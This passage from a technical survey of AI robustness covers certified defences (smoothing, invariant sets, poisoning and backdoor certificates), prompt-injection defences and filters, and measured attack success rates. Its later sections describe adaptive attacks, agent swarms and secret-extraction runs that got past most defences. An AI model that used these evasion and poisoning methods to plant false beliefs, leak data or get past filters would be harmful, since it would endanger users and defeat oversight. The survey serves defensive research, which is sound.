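Because the squares add up, an attacker who spreads a budget of 0.64 evenly over 100 steps can change each observation by 0.64/√100 = 0.064. If the attacker can instead change every observation by 0.064 however long the episode lasts, the total budget grows with the square root of the number of steps. The table applies the theorem to an agent that succeeds in 90% of unattacked episodes at σ = 0.5.

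| Steps attacked | Total budget used | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 88% |
| 25 | 0.32 | 74% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 50% |
| 400 | 1.28 | 10% |
| 900 | 1.92 | 0.5% |

If the update F is a contraction, the limit on how far a persistent attack can shift the model's beliefs is the same after 900 steps as after 100. Policy smoothing requires nothing of F, but its guarantee weakens to almost nothing as the attack continues. To guarantee a 50% success rate over 900 steps, the defender would have to triple the noise to σ = 1.5, and the agent would still have to succeed 90% of the time with that much noise in its observations.

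Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, one round of Pong (about 100 steps), the road-crossing game Freeway (250 steps), and Mountain Car, in which an agent has up to 999 steps to drive a car to its destination. They estimated each guarantee from 10,000 episodes, with 95% confidence. In Pong and the pole task, smoothed agents were guaranteed more reward against every attack within the budget than undefended agents earned against one practical attack. Kumar and colleagues' attack on the smoothed agents did much less damage than the certificate allowed, but they couldn't tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak.

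The method failed on a full game of Pong, which continues until one side has 21 goals. The certificate assumes a worst case in which any change can affect all future rewards. In Pong, little carries over between rounds except the paddles' positions and the ball's momentum. Kumar and colleagues also constructed a simple game in which an attack does exactly as much damage as their theorem allows, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming something about the game or the agent. For long sequences, a natural assumption is that earlier events lose their influence, which returns to the idea of forgetting.

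### CROP and the search through possible episodes

Wu and colleagues limit the attacker at each step instead of over the episode. It may change every one of H observations by up to ε, so its total budget is ε√H. One of their certificates concerns percentiles of the reward. The p-th percentile under attack is at least as high as the p′-th percentile without an attack, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H/σ)

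With ε = 0.064, H = 100 and σ = 0.5, the median reward under attack is at least the tenth percentile of the unattacked reward. The derivation assumes that the attacker's changes don't depend on the noise, but the theorem of Kumar and colleagues implies the same bound for an attacker who adapts.

Their other method of certifying reward avoids the factor √H. At each step, the agent estimates the value of every action by averaging over many noisy copies of its observation, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Wu and colleagues calculate which actions an attacker limited to ε could make it take. A program follows each of those actions to the next state and repeats the calculation there, building a tree of every episode the attacker could cause. The lowest reward of any episode in the tree is the guarantee. It also holds against an adaptive attacker, because the tree already contains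 all the attacker's options.

This search lets the defender account for what happens in the game. A step with a large radius adds no branches, and a changed action with no lasting effect reduces the reward only slightly. But the environment has to be deterministic, and the tree can become enormous. If the attacker can force either of two actions at each of 30 steps, there are over a billion possible episodes. Wu and colleagues limit the growth by discarding branches that can't affect the result and reusing earlier calculations.

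They certified agents from nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, the pole task and a motorway driving task. Over a wide range of ε, the guarantee from the search exactly matched the reward that agents earned under a real attack, so no better proof could have raised it. On Pong, though, the search gave useful guarantees only for small changes and little noise.

An agent's training made a large difference to its radius. On Freeway, agents trained with RadialRL, a method that trains against worst-case changes, had the largest radii, and more noise made their radii larger still. Agents trained ordinarily or on sample attacks had smaller radii that hardly improved with more noise. Wu and colleagues also found that some methods did equally well under attack but had very different certificates. They see this as a reason to certify, since nobody would have seen the difference from the attack results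 alone. It could also mean that the bounds are looser for some networks than for others.

### Regions that no allowed input can leave

Control theorists have another way to get a guarantee that holds for any number of steps. A set of beliefs S is invariant if F(b, x) is in S for every belief b in S and every input x that the attacker may supply. A belief that starts in S therefore stays in S after every update, even if the attacker acts at every step and adapts.

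Take the update

F(b, x) = tanh(2b) + x

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and suppose that the attacker can choose any x between −0.1 and 0.1. If b is at least 0.5, tanh(2b) is at least 0.76, so the next belief is at least 0.66. The beliefs above 0.5 therefore form an invariant set, and by symmetry so do those below −0.5. A model with this update could remember a yes or a no indefinitely under constant attack.

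This update isn't a contraction, because the distance between two beliefs close to zero roughly doubles at each step. The error recursion would therefore use ρ = 2 and give a bound that grows exponentially. An invariant set can limit the attacker while preserving a stored yes or no, which a contraction can't do. However, honest inputs no larger than 0.1 in magnitude can't correct a wrong belief either. An input of −2 would switch a yes to a no, so the certificate holds only if the attacker can't supply one.

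If the model also acts on the world, the set has to include the state of the world as well as the belief, because a false belief changes what the model does and so what it sees next. Consider a car that steers by camera. At each step it corrects half of its apparent distance from the centre of the lane, while an attacker can falsify that distance by up to 0.2 metres and the wind can move the car by up to 0.1 metres. If the true distance is y, the next distance is at most

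0.5|y| + 0.1 + 0.1

A car that starts within 0.4 metres of the centre will therefore always stay within that distance. If it has 0.5 metres to spare, the attacker can't force it out of its lane.

The proof depends on an accurate model of how the car responds to steering. When a neural network does the steering, the defender must also bound its output over all states in the set. Interval bound propagation can do this, but if the intervals are too wide, the car may seem able to leave a region that it can't leave.

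### Models that keep learning from hostile data

The same approach works for a shift stored in a model's weights. Each training example is then an input, and the weights θ take the place of the belief. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) consider a model that keeps learning from user feedback while an attacker watches it learn. Earlier certificates assumed that the attacker poisons the data without seeing how the model responds. Bose and colleagues present what they believe is the first general way to certify learning against an attacker who reacts as it goes along. They write the update as

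θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t))

where z(t) is the latest data point. With probability ε the attacker chooses it, and otherwise it is an honest sample. (Here ε is a share of the data, not the size of a change.) The attacker can see the entire history, including the weights. It can submit any point in an allowed set, for example any point that an outlier filter would accept.

This makes the attack a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The state is the model's current weights θ, the action is the poisoned point, and the attacker's reward is ℓ(θ), the harm those weights cause. The attacker tries to maximise the long-run average of ℓ.

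Finding its best strategy exactly is usually impractical, so Bose and colleagues calculate an upper limit instead. Let λ be any function of the weights. Their Theorem 1 states that the attacker's long-run average payoff is at most the largest value, over all weights θ and all allowed poisoned points, of

ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ)

where θ′ stands for the weights after one more update and E for the average over which data point arrives. They prove this with the duality theory of linear programs, but there is a more direct way to see it. Add up the expression over a long run. The λ(θ′) from each step cancels the −λ(θ) from the next, which leaves the total harm plus one λ term from each end of the run. Averaged over many steps, those two terms vanish. The average harm therefore equals the average of the expression, which can't exceed its largest value. As with an invariant set, a calculation about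 one step settles the question for all of them. Any λ gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for one that makes the limit low.

### A worked case: estimating an average

In one of Bose and colleagues' two main examples, a model estimates the average of a stream of numbers with the same kind of running average as before:

θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηz(t)

The learning rate η takes the place of 1 − ρ. Suppose 1% of the points come from an attacker who always submits a value 10 units above the true average. The incoming data are too high by 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 on average, so the estimate settles around a value 0.1 too high, whatever the learning rate. The bias is bounded, but it does not fade while the attack continues.

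An attacker who watches the estimate can do more damage. Chance will sometimes leave the estimate too low, and the attacker can then push it lower instead of pulling it back towards the truth. Theorem 1 can limit this attacker as well. Let the true average be 0, the variance of the honest data 1 and the learning rate 0.1, and let ℓ(θ) be the squared error θ². With λ(θ) = 6θ², the expression in the theorem is at most

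−0.14θ² + 0.108|θ| + 0.119

which is never more than 0.14. The average squared error is 0.053 without an attack and 0.114 with the constant attacker. No attacker who supplies 1% of the data, with values within 10 units of the truth, can raise it above 0.14. Much of the damage that the certificate allows is therefore within reach of a very simple attack.

The guarantee covers only the long-run average error, so the error can be much larger for short periods, and harm done in those periods may be permanent.

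### Tests of the dynamic certificate

Bose and colleagues first tried to protect estimates of a 20-dimensional average by adding noise to each update. They tuned the noise on 10 randomly generated datasets, tested it on 50 others, and report that the noise clearly beat having no defence. This is surprising, because independent noise in a linear update can only increase the worst-case expected squared error. By their formula, the certificate's value also rises with the noise. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for noise as a defence, although it doesn't affect the validity of Theorem 1.

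Bose and colleagues' experiments on classification are more informative. They had a model learn to tell two kinds of image apart, using digits, items of clothing and photographs, while an attacker supplied 1% to 5% of the data. They used an existing network, without training it further, to turn each image into features, then reduced these to 30 numbers. Only a linear classifier on top of the features kept learning.

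Regularisation, a steady pull of the weights towards zero, plays an important part in the proof. If s is the strength of the pull and no data point has a length above 1, an update can't take the weights from inside the ball of radius 1/s to outside it:

(1 − sη)(1/s) + η = 1/s

The ball is an invariant set, so even an attacker who controls every data point can't push the weights out of it. The certificate also bounds the harm that an attacker with a smaller share of the data can do inside the ball.

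Bose and colleagues then attacked the classifiers in three ways. Two attacks used the model's gradients to choose damaging points, and the third flipped the labels of real examples. All three did less harm than the certificates allowed. The certificates also helped Bose and colleagues choose training settings. For the task of telling 1 from 7, for instance, they chose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, and looked for settings that gave both a low error without an attack and a low certified limit with one.

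Bose and colleagues repeated this with HelpSteer, a dataset of ratings of chatbot responses that developers use to make language models more helpful. Their reward model learned to predict how helpful or correct a response was. With poorly chosen settings, both the attacks and the certificates showed much more possible harm. This is close to a real use, since companies train language models with reward models. But again only a linear model learned, this time on top of features from the language model BERT. They leave learning throughout a deep network to future work.

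### Counting poisoned examples

An older way to certify deep networks against poisoning treats the training process as a black box. In deep partition aggregation, the defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each part, and lets the networks vote. Adding or removing one training example changes only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 70 of 100 networks answer yes and 30 answer no, each vote the attacker flips cuts the lead by two, so the attacker needs at least 20 hostile examples to produce a tie. With 19 or fewer, the answer is guaranteed to stay yes, whatever the examples contain. A related method, bagging, trains each network on a random sample of the data.

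Each network, however, learns from only a hundredth of the data, and the defender has to train and run 100 of them. The certificate also covers a fixed number of hostile examples rather than a fixed share. If a model keeps learning from a stream in which 1% of the examples are hostile, about 20 will have arrived after 2,000 examples, and the guarantee for this answer will no longer hold. Bose and colleagues' certificate doesn't expire in this way, but it applies to much simpler models.

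Researchers have recently extended voting to language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies that an attacker who makes up to a certain number of changes to the training data can't force a particular word, or part of a word, into the output. Forcing a particular word can take more poison than merely changing the output. If 50 networks vote for "yes", 30 for "no" and 20 for "unsure", an attacker can make "no" win by moving 11 votes to it from "yes", but has to move 16 to make "unsure" win. The distinction is useful when one output would be dangerous and other errors would only be a nuisance.

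In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds training examples that make a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in its input. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) develops certificates against such attacks using f-divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. This is related to the overlapping clouds of randomised smoothing.

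### Barrier certificates for training

In *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) bring the methods of control theory to the training of neural networks. They treat gradient-based training as a dynamical system that moves the weights at each step, and ask whether poisoned data could lead it to an unsafe model. A barrier certificate can rule this out. In its simplest form it is a function C of the weights with three properties:

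- C is zero or less at every possible starting point.
- C is above zero for every unsafe model.
- No training step on allowed data can increase C.

Training that starts from weights with C ≤ 0 can then never reach an unsafe model. These weights form an invariant set, so the defender doesn't need to know which poisoned examples arrive or in what order.

Such a function is very hard to find by hand for a network with many weights. Taheri and colleagues therefore use a second neural network as the barrier and train it on a finite set of simulated training runs with poisoned data. They then calculate, with a stated level of confidence, how large a change to the data the barrier can withstand in runs it wasn't trained on. The method doesn't depend on the network's design or require advance knowledge of the attack, and they also extend it to hostile inputs after training.

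They report that it certified "non-trivial perturbation budgets" on three standard image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). If the result holds, it extends certificates for the learning process itself beyond the linear models of Bose and colleagues. However, the guarantee is statistical because it rests on a sample of poisoned runs. Its strength against a determined attacker depends on how well that sample represents the runs the attacker would choose.

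## The case for robust training and filters tested by attack

The certificates described so far cover small networks, simple models or narrowly defined attacks, but people already let language models read their email, browse the web and edit their code. Supporters of tested defences argue that these systems need lower risk now. In their view, a defence that makes successful attacks rare and expensive is worth having even if nobody can prove that it stops every attack. They hold AI to the standard of ordinary computer security, where perfect protection doesn't exist either. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a defender should aim to make attacks too costly for realistic attackers rather than impossible.

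Companies concede that the defences they rely on are imperfect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reduced the attack success rate to 1% in one test against an adaptive attacker, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described this as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

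### Adversarial training

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) calls adversarial training the standard way to make image classifiers robust. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on hostile images in 2014. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with the usual formulation, a minimax problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label and δ for the attacker's change. To find the inner maximum, the training program searches for the change that most increases the current network's loss. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than ε. After repeating these steps several times, it updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image.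 It then attacks the new weights, and so on.

Each step of the inner search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten search steps per update takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The search may also miss the worst change. A network can then learn to make the search fail without becoming robust, for instance by making its gradients uninformative. Testers guard against this with AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks. Croce and Hein used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found that the original tests had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points. Supporters can fairly reply that better testing exposed the error.

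Robustness usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs as well. Suppose, for example, that a classifier tells cats from dogs using 101 measurements. One measurement is +1 or −1 and indicates the right animal 90% of the time. Each of the other 100 averages only +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The average of those 100 is right 97.7% of the time, but only 2.3% of the time if an attacker can change every measurement by 0.4. The single large measurement is still right 90% of the time, because a change of 0.4 can't reverse its sign. A robust classifier would therefore rely mainly on that measurement and lose the extra accuracy that the other 100 provide on ordinary inputs.

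*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 robust models published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust model on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. When AutoAttack may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28%, which is about 18 more errors per 100 images.

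The loss is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the ten most robust models average 74.9% on ordinary images, 21 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they average 77.9%, 13 points below. Part of the gap exists because the best ordinary models use better designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the task. Developers can choose how much accuracy to give up. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) found that one setting in his training method raised robust accuracy while lowering ordinary accuracy.

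### Training language models to ignore injected instructions

A prompt injection can add whole paragraphs, so a small ε can't bound its size. Developers of language models instead train on examples of attacks and hope that the model learns the general rule.

StruQ, from 2024, uses special markers to separate the user's instruction from outside data such as a web page. The software removes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge them. Its developers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. Meta SecAlign gives the model two responses to each attacked example, one that follows the user and one that follows the injected instruction. Training raises the probability of the first response relative to the second.

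Circuit Breakers addresses jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers from a model. It changes the model's activations, the numbers the network calculates on the way to its output. Training pushes the activations for harmful answers away from their original direction and keeps those for harmless text close to their original values. A model that starts a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it coherently, whatever the prompt. The method works only if harmful content produces recognisable activations, and a false claim that one cloud provider is the best may produce much the same activations as a true one.

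Spotlighting requires no training. The software marks outside text, for example by inserting a special character between its words, and tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft uses it to isolate untrusted inputs.

Nasr and colleagues later tested 12 defences, including these four. Most of the 12 were first reported to have attack success rates close to zero. For Spotlighting, they measured rates as low as 1% with the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents. Their stronger attacks then broke the defences, and this is the sceptics' main evidence.

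Supporters can respond by training against a stronger attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find such weaknesses through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. The attacking model takes over the inner search of the minimax problem, and OpenAI uses its findings to fix weaknesses before wider release. OpenAI says it built the model because existing methods of attack testing don't scale and its latest models already score close to the maximum on common robustness tests. But the defender still learns only from attacks that the attacking model can find.

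### Filters and their false alarms

An input classifier checks a web page or email before the main model acts on it, and blocks or flags it if it seems to contain an attack. An output classifier checks what the model is about to write or do. Meta offers an input classifier and an auditor that checks an agent's behaviour. VentureBeat reports that together they cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%.

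Anthropic also uses two layers in some products. Probes inspect the results of tools such as web searches before the model acts on them, and a classifier blocks dangerous actions. If each layer missed 5% of attacks independently of the other, 0.25% would get past both. But if attacks that get past one layer also tend to get past the other, the combined miss rate could be close to 5%.

Filters also block honest inputs. Suppose one document in 10,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 99% of hostile documents but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. It will flag about 100 honest documents for each hostile one it catches. An assistant that discards everything flagged will lose a lot of true information.

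Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests show the same trade-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that the filters will continue to block some harmless uses out of caution. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing, and that Anthropic claims its safeguards are equally robust. If that claim is correct, many of the earlier blocks added no security.

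### Steadiness across turns

Most of these defences aim to stop a hostile instruction when it arrives. A developer can also train directly against belief shifts. In consistency training, the model sees a question x and an altered version x′ that adds irrelevant pressure, such as a user insisting on a wrong answer. Training then penalises the difference between its two responses:

penalty = D(response to x, response to x′)

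where D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Applied after several turns of conversation, this penalises something very close to the belief shift d(t).

However, a model could reduce this penalty to zero by ignoring everything after the question. The training examples must therefore include only additions that should make no difference. Someone has to decide which additions qualify, and the model may still generalise to ignoring good evidence.

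Balanced persuasion training addresses this by mixing two kinds of conversation. In half, the model starts with a right answer and the other speaker argues for a wrong one, so training rewards the model for holding firm. In the other half, the model starts with a wrong answer and training rewards it for accepting the correction. A model that never changes its answer, or always does, gets only half of these cases right, so a model has to judge the arguments to do better. Defenders need this selective updating, which many models lacked on safety questions in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*.

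The method needs questions with known answers. It can teach a model to reject a false date, but trainers often have no agreed answer to questions such as which supplier a company should choose, and an attacker can concentrate on those.

A defender can also limit drift in the activations while the model runs. Suppose that tests have identified a direction v, a vector of length 1, along which activations move as a conversation pulls the model away from its normal behaviour. If h is the current activation and a is the lowest normal value of h·v, the defence makes this correction whenever h·v falls below a:

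h → h + (a − h·v)v

If h·v is normally between 8 and 12 and a hostile conversation has lowered it to 3, the correction raises it to 8 and leaves the components at right angles to v unchanged. The limit applies even to wording the defender has never seen. But it bounds only one component of the difference between the attacked and clean runs, and an activation can have thousands. The hostile text also remains in the conversation, so the defence has to repeat the correction at every step. If the lower limit a is too high, it will also block legitimate changes in the model's behaviour.

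OpenAI states that new training techniques made a current model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer trajectories. This is the developer's own assessment, and a model that resists jailbreaks may still adopt false beliefs.

### Attack rates in 2026

Anthropic published some of the most detailed test results in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. One test used 28 scenarios from the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers hid instructions to make an agent leak private data, destroy files or make payments. Gray Swan had collected the attacks in a public competition, and Anthropic used 1,130 that worked well across several models. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once. Its last column is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming that attempts are independent.

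| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The attacks came from an earlier competition, so nobody had designed them specifically for Opus 5.

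Anthropic also used Shade, a tool that improves its attacks automatically. In 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. Probes reduced these figures to 0.18% of attempts and four scenarios. Shade had already refined its attacks on the same scenarios against earlier models, though not against Opus 5. In a separate test of web browsing, 3.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. With both layers of filters, none of 1,290 attempts across 129 scenarios succeeded. If those scenarios are a fair sample, attacks of this kind can probably break less than about 2.3% of similar scenarios.

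Attack success rates depend heavily on the task and on how the attack arrives. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker's chance of success was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fails when an attack arrives directly in the chat, but fails more often when it arrives through tools and outside content. Memory attacks also usually come from outside content.

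iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* has since reported independent figures from Gray Swan. Within 15 attacks, the attack success rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models came close behind Google's. A gap this large makes it hard to argue that defences achieve nothing, even if part of it reflects other differences between the models.

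These tests may not detect a false belief, though. Gray Swan's scenarios count harmful actions such as leaks and payments, so an assistant that read a hostile page, did nothing harmful and later recommended the attacker's product would pass.

### Low rates over many exposures

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

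1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 1%, this gives a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and the 63% chance after 100 mentioned earlier. At p = 0.2%, it takes 347 attempts to reach 50%, so the lower rate only delays a success.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the table above suggests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5 in which the difference is even clearer. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

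One likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average. If every scenario has that same success rate, the attacker will succeed in 63% of them within 100 attempts. If half are immune and half have a 2% rate, the attacker will succeed in only 43%. And if one scenario in 100 always yields to the attack and the rest never do, the figure stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. For a given average rate, the defender therefore does worst when all scenarios have the same rate and attempts are independent, as long as the attacker doesn't learn from failures. An adaptive attacker does learn, so the success rate may rise from one attempt to the next.

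Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Suppose each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, and the defender notices 5% of failed attempts and then shuts the attacker out. The attacker's overall chance of success is then only about 4%, however many times they try. But this protection disappears if the attacker can return under a new name or place hostile text on many unrelated websites.

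How long a shift lasts also matters. Suppose an assistant reads one hostile page after another, and each has a 0.2% chance of planting a false belief. If the software clears any such belief after 20 pages, the assistant will hold at least one about 4% of the time. If the beliefs go into a memory that nobody clears, the assistant has about an 86% chance of holding at least one after 1,000 pages. A rate that is acceptable for a single conversation may therefore be too high for a system that keeps its memory between conversations.

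### Robustness as attacker cost

Attack success rates don't measure the effort each attempt takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the term "work factor" from computer security, where it means the effort needed to break a system. They measure it in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. For each model and attack, they plot the share of harmful requests that succeed against the average computation used, then find the amount of computation at which half succeed.

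The table shows how much computation, in trillions of operations, each of three jailbreak methods needed to reach 50% success against three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The gradient attack uses the model's internals to choose a string of symbols to add to the request. The rewriting attack has another language model revise the request after each failure. The template attack inserts the request into prewritten prompts that disguise it.

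| Model size (parameters) | Gradient | Rewriting | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest, but the template attack takes only 2.8 times as much. An attacker will choose the method that needs less compute, so breaking a defence takes only as much compute as the least demanding attack that succeeds. Much of the twentyfold increase also comes from each step of the gradient attack taking more compute on a larger model, so it doesn't mean the larger model resists 20 times as many steps.

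Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that more training can reduce the computation an attack needs. They tested successive versions of Tulu 3, another open model. The template attack needed 52 trillion operations to reach 50% success after the first stage of fine-tuning, but only 26 trillion after two further stages. A Qwen3 model with special safety training took more computation to attack by rewriting than the ordinary version did, but less to attack with the gradient method. Defenders therefore need to repeat the measurements for several attacks after each change to the model. These measurements may still overestimate the computation an attacker needs, because Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed only ten queries per attack and didn't tailor the attacks to each defence.

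Whether a given cost deters an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Suppose placing a hostile text where an assistant will read it costs $1. Each success then costs $5 at a 20% success rate and $500 at 0.2%. The higher cost would deter a spammer who earns $10 from each victim, but would hardly deter a supplier hoping to win the finance chief's contract, which was worth millions. Computation is often a small part of the cost. In Robey's 2024 experiments, the rewriting attack took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a jailbreak.

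Attackers can also use one attack against many victims. Anthropic notes that one hostile text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed gradient attacks on a small open model and then used them against a larger model of a different generation. The attacks succeeded on 15% of requests, and a larger budget barely raised that rate. Transferred attacks are therefore weaker, but an attacker who finds one that works doesn't have to repeat the search.

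## The case that no such defence is reliable

Sceptics mainly cite defences that looked nearly perfect in their developers' tests and then failed against adaptive attacks. Some also offer proofs that certain kinds of filter can never be complete. The attack experiments are more convincing than the proofs, but they mostly measure leaked secrets, harmful answers and unwanted actions rather than shifted beliefs.

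### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used four methods to attack the 12 defences in their October 2025 study, and for each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work. The methods were gradient attacks, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding it for successes), an automated search in which a language model writes variations on the best attempts so far, and an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

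The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives six of the results.

| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text | above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model's activations | 100% |
| Protect AI | Classifies inputs | above 90% |
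| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 76% |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign.

MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request. If the model takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the outside text, so MELON flags it. The search attack had a 76% success rate when the attackers had no information about how MELON works. Its success rate rose to 95% when they knew the full design, because the search found text that the model followed only in the first run.

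On a sample of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer who tests only with automated attacks may therefore overestimate a defence.

These attackers had advantages that a real one might lack. The search attack on the classifiers used their confidence scores after each attempt, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computation. Someone who hides text on a web page gets no such feedback from the victim's assistant, although they may be able to practise on their own copy of the same product. The rates come from different tests, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

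Nasr and colleagues don't dismiss all adversarial training. In image classifiers, it produced real robustness when training searched for the most damaging change to the image at every step, as in the minimax formulation. They compare the three training-based defences they broke to earlier image defences that had trained against fixed or weak attacks. Their results therefore leave open how well training against a strong, constantly improving attacker would work.

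### Other defences and newer models

Other researchers have found the same pattern, with varying numbers. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues got past eight defences against prompt injection more than half the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. It compares the best attack of each kind on several defences, including PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign. For the small open model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks on the strongest defences succeeded up to 50% of the time.

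Nasr and colleagues had broken the same three defences at rates of 71% to 96%. The tests differ, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, but weaker attacks may explain part of the gap. Any measured success rate is a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

*RAISED* (2026) presents a training method against prompt injection and tests it with an adaptive attack. In most cases the attacking program never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness, because the attack may have been too weak. *MINE* (2026) presents a defence that removes suspicious passages from documents, and reports that an adaptive attack on it had success rates of 4.8% and 23.2% on two sets of questions. Those rates are low for an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, but they come from a single attack designed by the people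 who built the defence.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from Gray Swan's public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To find out whether this means the problem is solved, they tested models with a group of AI agents that search for attacks together.

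Kurakin and colleagues tested models on 100 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks an assistant to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make it record some health data instead. An attack counts as successful only if the assistant calls the tool the attacker wanted with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted. A capable enough group of attacking agents could reliably trick even models that do well in public tests, and every model tested became much less resistant as the agents became more capable. If this holds generally, an unchanged defence can get weaker as attackers gain access to better models.

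Kurakin and colleagues deliberately chose harmless goals. A model may refuse to leak a password because it recognises the harm, even if it would otherwise have obeyed the injected instruction. A false claim about a cloud provider gives the model no such warning, so these results are probably a better guide to belief shifts than tests with obviously harmful goals. But the researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside its Gemini models, so the Gemini results show only how vulnerable the models are without them.

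### The filter that held

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested defences against a persistent attacker. They put three secrets in the standing instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its built-in safety filters off, and had another copy of the model try to extract them. The attacker made ten attempts per round and used the replies to improve the next round. It made more than 20,000 attempts across nine configurations, including one with no defence.

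The table shows when five of the defences first had a critical leak, which usually meant that all three secrets came out.

| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Filtering the user's input | 39 |
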